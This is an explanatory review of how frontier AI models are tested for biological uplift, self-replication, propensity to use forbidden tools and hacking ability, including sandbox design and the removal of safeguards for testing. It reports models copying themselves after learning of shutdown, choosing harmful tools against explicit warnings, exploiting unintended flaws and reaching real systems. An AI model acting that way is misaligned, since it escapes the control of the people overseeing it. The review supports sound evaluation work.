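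Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was another cause.

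Their argument concerns the task of joining pieces of DNA, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces, a step that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group counted as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so the hands-on work looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

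Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 avoid several important mistakes that the 2025 models made. The researchers chose this step partly because they expected models to be good at it, and nobody knows how the people with the wrong pieces would have done with the right ones. But the reanalysis is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result will keep holding for novices.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial gives this mixed support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a step the researchers had expected to be difficult, but few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

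The table gives the main results. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference.

| Study | Task | People | Result with a model, divided by result without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Written research tasks | 100 | 1.15, not significant | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| RAND | Attack plans | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Acquisition plans | Not published | 2.1, significant; 1.5 in a later trial, not significant | Vaccaro and colleagues |
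| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Acquisition plans | Not published | 2.5, significant | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Laboratory plan for a virus | 21 | 1.97 | Vaccaro and colleagues; Anthropic (people) |
| Several models | Eight sets of computer tasks | 57 | 4.16, significant | Zhang and colleagues |
| Active Site, several models | Three central laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79, not significant | Hong and colleagues |

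Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this ratio as the standard measure of uplift because it has no units, so researchers can use it to compare very different tasks. Chan and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the existing estimates directly. A ratio of success rates is easy to interpret, but a ratio of rubric scores depends on how the rubric awards points. If one group scores 20 and the other 10, the ratio is 2. If the rubric gave everybody ten extra points for easy items, the same plans would score 30 and 20, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

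### Why a failure says more than a success

Developers use proxy tasks mainly to rule out danger. If a model can't help with an easier task that an attack would also require, it probably can't help with the attack. Success on the easier task doesn't show that the model can help with the attack, which involves other obstacles. Ho and Berg apply this reasoning to the biological benchmarks in general, as Li and colleagues did to WMDP.

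When a test is easier than the real task, failing it can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass their test 95% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. A fail would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%, while a pass would raise it only to 15%. If harmless models passed as often as dangerous ones, a pass would not change the testers' estimate at all.

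A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the attack requires the ability that the task measures and the attacker has no other way of getting it, such as recruiting someone who has it. The testers must also have got the model to perform as well as it can. Even then, the failure is reassuring only about the model they tested, not later ones.

An uplift study may also find "no significant difference" because it had too few participants, even if the model does help. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would worry them, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim safety, researchers should then show that the true effect is probably smaller than that limit. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. By this standard the Active Site trial is more informative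 than it first appears, because the interval for its main measure stops at 2.62. But fivefold is a generous limit. Few people would call a model safe if it raised novices' success from 7% to 30%, yet that increase would be under the limit.

### Epoch AI's criticism and the case for precaution

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies described most of the rest so briefly that outsiders could not tell what those tests measured. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they had done any such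 tests.

Ho and Berg also found that the evaluations did not fully address the objections of those most sceptical of the risk. These sceptics say that an amateur would lack physical skill in the laboratory and access to a well-equipped one, and a written test measures neither. Ho and Berg think the objection about physical skill is somewhat overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. But they accept that only physical trials are likely to settle the matter.

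Despite this criticism, Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and it called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. That position can be reasonable even when the evidence is weak, because a missing filter could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than unnecessarily blocking some legitimate questions from biologists.

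The co-author writing for METR points out that safeguards can take teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to reveal a danger will not have them ready. Using them early also gives the developer time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions the model refuses.

Precautions are easiest to defend when they are minor. A developer can justify adding a filter when it is unsure of the risk, but cancelling a release or banning downloadable models is far more disruptive, and the people affected will want better evidence. Some therefore argue for harder tests, so that a pass would be meaningful evidence. The METR post argues for spending less time proving that today's models are safe and more on how to recognise a dangerous one. Ho and Berg also think that reducing the uncertainty may require harder tests.

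Active Site's trial was a harder test, but it still left out much of what a real attempt at a weapon involves. Participants were given a laboratory and supplies, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Ho and Berg warn that such simplifications can make uplift look too large. Other differences could make it look too small, because eight weeks is short compared with a real attempt and a determined attacker would try harder than a paid participant. Nobody knows whether the trial overstates or understates uplift overall.

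Since then, developers have largely stopped trying to rule out the lower level of danger. Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and now concentrates on whether they could help create new ones. The same problem arises at this higher level, where the tests are newer and there are fewer of them. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the higher level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, encouraged the company to work with third parties on new tests for the higher level and to run larger studies with people.

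### Measuring how well a proxy predicts

Testers usually justify a proxy task by arguing that it resembles the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the resemblance instead and then checking whether similar tasks produce similar results.

Researchers would first describe every task by a list of numbers. The proposal's example uses 18, covering the task's difficulty, the fields of knowledge it requires, the resources it takes and the risk it carries. A formula turns two such lists into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on pairs of tasks and see how well the result on one predicts the result on the other. Before anyone relied on a proxy, it would have to predict well among tasks within a chosen range of similarity, with a suggested minimum out-of-sample R² above 0.25.

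R² is the share of the variation in one set of results that a prediction accounts for. "Out-of-sample" means that researchers check the prediction on cases they did not use to make it. In the simplest case, where they predict one set of results from another, R² is the square of the correlation between the two sets, so an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Up to three quarters of the variation may then remain unexplained.

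The improvement looks even smaller when measured by the size of the errors. The typical error shrinks to the square root of the unexplained share, so with 0.75 unexplained, predictions from the proxy would still be off by about 87% as much as always guessing the average. If uplift on dangerous tasks averaged 2, with a typical spread of 1 either side, a proxy that just met the requirement would reduce that spread to 0.87. When it predicted an uplift of 2, the true figure could easily be 3.

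The appendix to the proposal sets a much lower minimum correlation, 0.25. Squaring that gives about 0.06, which leaves 94% of the variation unexplained. Either figure might do as a first check that a proxy is better than nothing, but both are too low for a decision about a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

The worked example in the appendix gives two tasks, one harmless and one not, a similarity score of 0.78, which a curve converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues made up the numbers for illustration and say that experimental data should replace them. With the current numbers, the curve depends only weakly on similarity. A similarity of 0 would still give a 68% chance, and a similarity of 1 would give 91%. It is also odd to include risk among the 18 numbers, because a good proxy should differ from the real task in risk.

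Validating a proxy for a dangerous task requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task itself, which the proxy is meant to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues would start with tasks that are safe enough to test and then extend the findings to the dangerous ones, but nobody can check that extension. Each pair of tasks would also require two uplift studies, and a trustworthy correlation requires many pairs. The field has published perhaps a dozen studies, on tasks that researchers chose for other purposes. The proposal would still help even before the data existed, because testers would have to state publicly how they think their proxy resembles the threat.

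### Weak elicitation, saturated tests and slow trials

Even a well-chosen proxy task can give a misleading result if people use the model badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. In Anthropic's trial of laboratory plans, Mythos Preview on its own averaged 4.0 critical mistakes over five runs, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. In Active Site's study, 40% of the people with models never showed them a picture, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra practice might not have helped much.

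An uplift study therefore measures the model and its users together, and the users may get better at using it. The METR post adds that outsiders can take months to build the tools that make a new model most useful. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, which would show how much of its ability the participants failed to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did, so the same novices might also get better advice now without having learned anything.

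Some tests let a model score well without the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the right answers may tend to be longer than the wrong ones, so a model can often pick them without understanding the subject. Automatic grading creates a similar problem. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss. The company worries that the grading may accept designs that would not work biologically and reject others that would.

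Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview left out every biological test on which Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of the useful range. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still reported results on two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Both scores are above the company's 0.80 threshold for a notable score, but Mythos Preview had already passed that threshold on both tasks, so the new results added little information.

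Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analyzed individual questions using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. A question that every model answers correctly cannot show which model is better. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a group of hard ones still did. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. Discarding the easy questions would therefore make the tests more useful, but a high score would still not prove that a model is dangerous.

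Trials with people also go out of date, but because they take so long. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to the METR post, and a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

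The post suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This would work for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not for one that people can download. If a later trial finds a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards on the model it runs, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a set limit. But there are few past trials to learn from, and many benchmarks no longer distinguish one new model from the next, so for now the only way to find out a new model's uplift is to run a trial. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more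 capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of how much laboratory skill matters.

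## Testing self-replication in separate steps

An AI model replicates itself if it obtains computing power, copies itself there and keeps the copy running without human help. The copy must include the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and the software that lets the model act, such as the program that passes its commands to a computer. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, also require the copy to be able to do whatever the original could, including replicating again, and to keep working after somebody switches the original off.

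A developer can normally stop a misbehaving model by shutting down the computers it runs on, but this no longer works once there are copies on machines the developer doesn't know about.

The most direct test of self-replication would be dangerous. Testers would give a model some money and an internet connection and see whether it could set up a copy of itself outside anyone's control. If it succeeded, they would have caused the event they feared and might be unable to reverse it. Even a failed attempt could do damage, because the model might deceive a real company or break into somebody's computer.

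Testers therefore divide replication into steps and test each one separately, using simulated services. For example, a model might have to use pretend money to rent a computer from a simulated cloud provider. The computer it receives is another machine inside the sandbox. Nobody outside the test can lose anything, and passing one step doesn't put a working copy of the model on the internet.

### RepliBench

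The best-known set of such tests is RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. It has 20 evaluations in four groups: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require of new customers. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

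The report gives scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best on the early steps, such as getting money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machine and keep their access to it.

AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model that passes them might still fail to replicate itself under real conditions. It thought models were unlikely to succeed under those conditions. But the report covers only models released up to October 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

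### Copying as part of an ordinary job

Researchers in Shanghai instead gave models a routine job in which making copies of themselves was one possible response, without telling them to replicate. In the first version, the model had to keep an online service running smoothly as demand changed. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means development or release should stop. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

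Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, made the job harder. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the model had to keep the service available. The test had four milestones:

1. The model notices that copies are disappearing.
2. It decides to do something about it.
3. It launches at least one new copy.
4. It sets up a separate service that the automatic process does not shut down.

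Of the 21 model variants, 18 reached the first two milestones in every trial. On average, the variants launched a copy in 62% of trials but reached the last milestone in only 12%, and 14 of them never reached it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it most often, in 70% of trials. Many of the others kept adding copies to the original service, where the process shut them down again. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

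Some models also made far more copies than the job required. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 80% of its trials and completed the task in 20%. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which applies the same measures to 21 AI agents, keeps its risk score separate from the success rate. This seems right, since a model can fail at its task and still flood a system with copies.

It is debatable whether this is the behaviour people fear. A human administrator asked to keep a service available might well start another copy of it, and nobody would call that an escape. Also, the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their makers' computers, so the copies they launched presumably did not contain their weights. Those copies would not be complete replicas by the definition in Liu, Yu and colleagues' own report, which requires a model to copy its weights.

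### Claims that models had already replicated

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI models had replicated themselves. Both models were free to download and weaker than the best of the time. The researchers told each one to replicate itself on the machine it was running on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 5 of 10. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the model shut down its own process by mistake.

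The 2025 follow-up tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters (weights), few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google, which had tested stronger models on separate steps and reported little risk. Pan and colleagues argue that testing the whole process is more informative, because installing some other model, as in OpenAI's and Google's tests, does not produce a copy that can copy itself. They also complain that the two companies published too little about the software around their models for anyone to reproduce the tests, whereas the Fudan team released its own software.

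Both points are fair, but the Fudan set-up took care of many of the steps in advance. In the 2024 experiments, the model was told to replicate and started in a folder containing its own software and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. It did not have to steal its weights, earn money or persuade anyone to rent it a computer. The 2025 definition likewise assumes a target device that the system "has access to". The experiments therefore show that fairly weak models could complete the last steps under easy conditions, which is less than the announcement suggested.

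In its 2025 RepliBench tests, AISI found that even the best models struggled to copy themselves onto new machines, although the Fudan team had seen weaker models launch copies of themselves a year earlier. AISI's version of the step was probably harder, again because of how much help the models got.

The Fudan team's claims about shutdown need similar care. In 2024, a system copied itself before the researchers switched it off, but they had added code that instructed it to do so. The 2025 paper reports more troubling cases, in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that it would be shut down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. These successful runs do not show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use.

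### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published a test in which models themselves had to hack into the target machines. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the replicas could continue the attack from the new machine.

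Palisade still made the task easier than real life by deliberately putting weaknesses in the target machines. Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a downloadable model, instead. This is a reasonable way to test the skill, but these models were not copying themselves. An outside expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no case of anybody doing this outside a test. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using such agents for familiar kinds of hacking than about a model spreading by itself.

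The next experiments concerned cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models might be months away from being able to spread across such devices, with no central point to switch off. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers themselves ran a larger model across 15 television boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 100-word answer would take almost six minutes.

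The researchers ran the main test behind a firewall, on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was the only downloadable model to complete the copying cycle. It reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. But the imitation devices did not require a login, and they were too small to run the model that directed the copying. That model stayed on a separate server.

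Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication or hacking, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. He is right that this was not self-replication in the strict sense, because switching off the server would have stopped the process. His complaint about the set-up is weaker, because Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. This makes the failures informative, since the other downloadable models that could not complete the cycle even with open devices and a separate server would probably do no better without that help.

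The forecast is less certain than the experimental results. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, which they call a rough estimate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would be able to pass the simplified test, but not necessarily to spread across real devices.

The table compares what each set-up supplied.

| Test | What the set-up supplied | Best result | Source |
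|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | A suitable machine, the weights and software, an instruction to replicate | 9 of 10 trials | Pan and colleagues |
| Fudan, 2025 | The weights and software, a device within reach, an instruction to replicate | 11 of 32 systems succeeded | Pan and colleagues |
| Shanghai, 2026 | A running service, permission to start more copies | 70% of trials | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
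| Palisade, 2026 | Machines with planted weaknesses; for closed models, another model's weights | 81% of attempts | The Decoder |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Devices without a login, a separate server for the directing model | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials | The Dispute Index |

### From separate steps to the whole chain

None of these experiments covers every step from earning money to staying on a machine unnoticed. RepliBench covers more of the steps but tests them separately, so it is hard to estimate from its results how often a model would complete all of them in a row.

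An average score across separate tasks doesn't show whether a model could complete the whole chain. A model that always passed seven of 11 tasks and never passed the other four would score 64% but would never complete a chain that required all 11.

A model's chance of completing the chain is its chance of passing the first step, times its chance of passing the second *given that it has passed the first*, and so on. Separate tests do not measure those later chances, because testers start each test afresh. If a model passes each of four steps 60% of the time in separate tests, multiplying the rates gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, but its actual chance of completing the chain may be different.

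The difference matters when failures are related. Suppose the model passes every step on half of all computer systems, but passes each step only 20% of the time on the other half. Its average on each step is still 60%, but it completes the chain in about 50% of attempts, almost four times the rate obtained by multiplying the step averages.

Retries also raise the model's chance of passing each step, from 60% to about 94% if it gets up to three independent tries. The table shows how much the estimated chance of completing the whole task can vary even when every step has the same 60% pass rate.

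| Assumption about the four steps | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Failures are unrelated, one try each | 13% |
| The same attempts fail at every step | 60% |
| Every attempt fails at some step | 0% |
| Failures are unrelated, up to three tries each | 77% |

A model can also retry the whole chain. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A low chance of success on a single attempt is therefore not very reassuring when thousands of people can run the model.

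Other factors reduce the chance that a model could replicate itself. A failed attempt in the real world may prevent the model from trying again, for instance if a cloud provider closes the account. AISI points out that a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and separate pass rates don't measure the risk of detection. Mistakes can also build up from step to step. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made errors when combining them.

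Multiplying some published milestone rates gives the wrong overall success rate. In the Shanghai test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates for the four milestones were 100%, 100%, 70% and 70%. Multiplying them gives 49%, but the model completed the task in 70% of trials. Each rate appears to be a share of all trials, not just those that reached the previous milestone, so the last one is already the overall success rate.

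*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a model's scores for harmful motives, dangerous abilities and evading monitoring to predict loss of control in general, rather than self-replication specifically. Across 13 models, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in contained simulations. This suggests that such a product can help rank models, although the sample is small and the product is not a probability. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

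The Fudan team has good reason to prefer testing the whole process, since a model then has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. But a whole-process test is only as hard as the parts the testers leave to the model. Separate tests are still useful for finding a necessary step that a model cannot complete alone.

### Whether a model would choose to

A model that can replicate itself may never try to. By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. It would be reckless to test whether a model will try by giving it the real means to escape, so *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tools. These were described as having dangerous powers that they did not have.

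Each scenario gives the model a job and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The researchers explicitly warn the model not to use the harmful tool and explain the consequences. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, and the researchers increase the pressure, for example by tightening a deadline or offering the model more autonomy. Because both tools would do the job, the choice reflects the model's inclination rather than its skill. The 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, cover self-proliferation, hacking, and biological and chemical security.

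Models rarely chose the harmful tool without pressure but chose it much more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest under pressure, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest among the models the researchers highlight. The harmful tool's name also made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the name made the harm obvious and 59.3% when it sounded innocent, even though the description and the warning stayed the same. Part of the model's caution was apparently a reaction to alarming words.

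Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's inclination had little to do with its general ability, and that models often broke safety rules they could state correctly. A developer therefore cannot infer good behaviour from a model's answers about safety, or assume that a more capable model will behave better.

The test is deliberately harsh. The safe tool never works, so the model has to either use the harmful one or leave the job unfinished, and few real jobs force that choice. A model may also realise that the tools are fake and treat the scenario as a game. The overall scores combine four subjects on which models behave differently, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.0% is not the chance that it would try to replicate. The scores are more useful for comparing models under the same pressure and for finding weaknesses, such as o4-mini's reliance on names, before a model has access to real tools.

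## Isolating a model and switching off its safeguards

PropensityBench could use fake tools because it tested only what a model would choose to do, but a test of hacking ability needs tools that work. The model runs real commands against real software, often without some of its usual safeguards, and testers rely on isolation to keep it from reaching other people's computers. Developers and government institutes ran their hacking tests this way until the summer of 2026, when models in several tests reached real organisations' systems.

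### What the hacking tests measure

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' safety frameworks mostly set limits on a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and its ability to carry out a whole attack without human help. In most hacking tests the model works alone, so the results are better evidence of what it can do alone than of how much it would help a novice.

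Both Anthropic and AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which the model may use any method to reach hidden text, called the flag, on another machine in a fictional network. Grading is simple because the model either finds the right text or doesn't.

*Cybench* (2024) collects 40 such challenges from hacking competitions for people. It rates each challenge by how long the first people to solve it took, such as two minutes for one of the easiest. It also divides the challenges into smaller questions, so testers can see how far a model got on a challenge it failed. Even with these questions to guide them, the eight models in the original study each solved only two to seven of the 40. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, as reported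 in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, so it chose challenges it could run automatically, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that a real attacker rarely has an objective as clear as the ones these challenges set, and that models may have seen the solutions to public challenges in training. Developers also give their models different tools, which makes the models' scores hard to compare.

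A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, in which the model must steal data from a simulated company's internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the score depends on how far the model gets. AISI has also built a range with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

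Results on a range depend heavily on how long testers let the model work. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's two ranges and found that every tenfold increase in the computation a model could use added roughly the same amount of progress, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers stopped early. *Computing* reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack from start to finish.

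Ranges can be fairly large. One in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) imitates a technology company, with about 20 machines in seven parts of a network. An AI attacker took it over when it had no defenders. Ranges often have none, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so a model that succeeds on one might still fail against a company with attentive security staff.

### From finding a flaw to using it

Other tests use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 flaws that the makers of 188 programs had already fixed. The model gets a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Software then runs the input on both versions, and it must crash the old version but not the repaired one.

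CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, based on how much the model is told. On the hardest level it gets no description of the flaw, and on the easiest it gets both the description and the repair. At the standard level, the best model in 2025 succeeded 22% of the time. The flaws all concern how programs handle memory, so the score doesn't show whether a model can exploit a weak password or trick an employee. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws and tests whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it.

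Triggering a flaw often only crashes a program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn a flaw into an attack. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must use the flaw to run code without permission. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. A flag proves that the model gained the forbidden access, and an AI judge then checks whether it used the intended flaw.

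The researchers switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory, and gave the models two hours per task. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The models could therefore sometimes defeat standard defences, but less often than the first results suggest.

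The table compares what the tests require.

| Test | Size | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 challenges | Retrieve a hidden text |
| The Last Ones | One attack of 32 steps | Get through a simulated company's network and steal data |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Trigger a flaw from its description |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 flaws | Find, demonstrate and repair a flaw |
| ExploitGym | 898 tasks | Use a known flaw to gain forbidden access |

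Two features of ExploitGym make isolation more important. First, models can capture a flag through a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview did this for 69 of its 226 flags, and GPT-5.5 for 90 of its 210. Models that take whatever route works may also attack machines other than the one testers had in mind. Second, Wang, Schiller and colleagues do not have a known solution for every task, and some tasks may be impossible. This makes it harder for a model to succeed from memory, but a persistent model may spend hours looking for another way to get the flag.

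### The layers of a sandbox

The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox, so its weights don't have to be on the machine where its commands run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a system in which a control program takes each command the model writes, runs it inside the sandbox and returns the result. AISI recognised that a model might one day try to attack the control program from inside the sandbox. METR and the American government's testing centre, among others, have adopted parts of the toolkit.

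One layer of protection is to run the model's commands inside a container or a virtual machine. Both are meant to stop the model from damaging the host computer or reading other people's files. A container is a walled-off part of a computer that shares the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine is the stronger barrier, and AISI offers it for high-risk tests.

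ExploitGym uses both containers and virtual machines. Each model works in a container separate from its target, with limited memory and processing power so that a runaway program can't slow down everything else. For the Linux tasks, the target is a virtual machine, which makes sense because those tasks involve attacking the core of the operating system, and containers share that core with the computer they run on. The model can have the target reset to a clean state after a failed attempt.

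Network limits are meant to stop the model from contacting outside computers. By default, a model in ExploitGym can reach only the test's internal network. Any outside connection goes through a program that allows only a short list of approved sites.

The approved sites mostly supply software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own. Without them, a model might fail a hacking task only because a common tool was missing. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, its sandboxes instead got packages from an internal service that kept copies of public ones, so they did not have to contact public sites directly. OpenAI also expected this to be more reliable.

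Testers also try to keep valuable credentials, such as passwords and access keys, out of the sandbox, because a model that stole them could get into systems that the network limits don't cover. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on dedicated computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The separation at OpenAI was less complete, because many sandboxes shared one login for the package service. That login was only supposed to let models fetch packages, but sharing it made it harder to tell which run had done what.

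These layers protect different things. A virtual machine can keep a model away from the institute's own files but still let it contact other people's websites. Testers also built many of the layers to prevent accidents, and these may not be enough to contain a model that tries to escape. When AISI released its toolkit, it was mainly concerned that a model would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already testing whether models could escape from a sandbox on purpose.

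### Why testers switch safeguards off

A public model has several kinds of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. Separate programs, called filters or classifiers, check its inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. Developers may also add standing instructions to every conversation and monitor how people use the model.

These safeguards can hide nearly all of the hacking ability a test is meant to measure. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, the filters blocked all its attempts to attack the targets, 88% of them before the model had used any tools. With the filters off, the model completed 120 tasks, so anyone who saw only the filtered results might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't hack.

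Developers need to know a model's underlying ability because safeguards can fail. An attacker might find a wording that the filters miss, or steal the model and run it without them. Developers also can't decide how strong the filters should be without knowing what they have to block. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing a model before and after adding safeguards, with a further round as close to release as possible to account for improvements from late training.

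### Filters off and "helpful-only"

Switching off the filters leaves the model's own training unchanged, so it may still refuse. In the ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 23 times. A "helpful-only" model lacks the safety training and complies with whatever the user asks. Anthropic sometimes tests such versions, but the models in the incidents it disclosed in July 2026 had kept their safety training and lacked only the filters and monitoring.

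A helpful-only model that fails a task probably couldn't do it with the tools and time it had, but a model with only its filters off may have been unwilling. Outright refusals are easy to count, but a model can also just give up. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 7 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable, so its score doesn't show whether it was worse at hacking or just less persistent.

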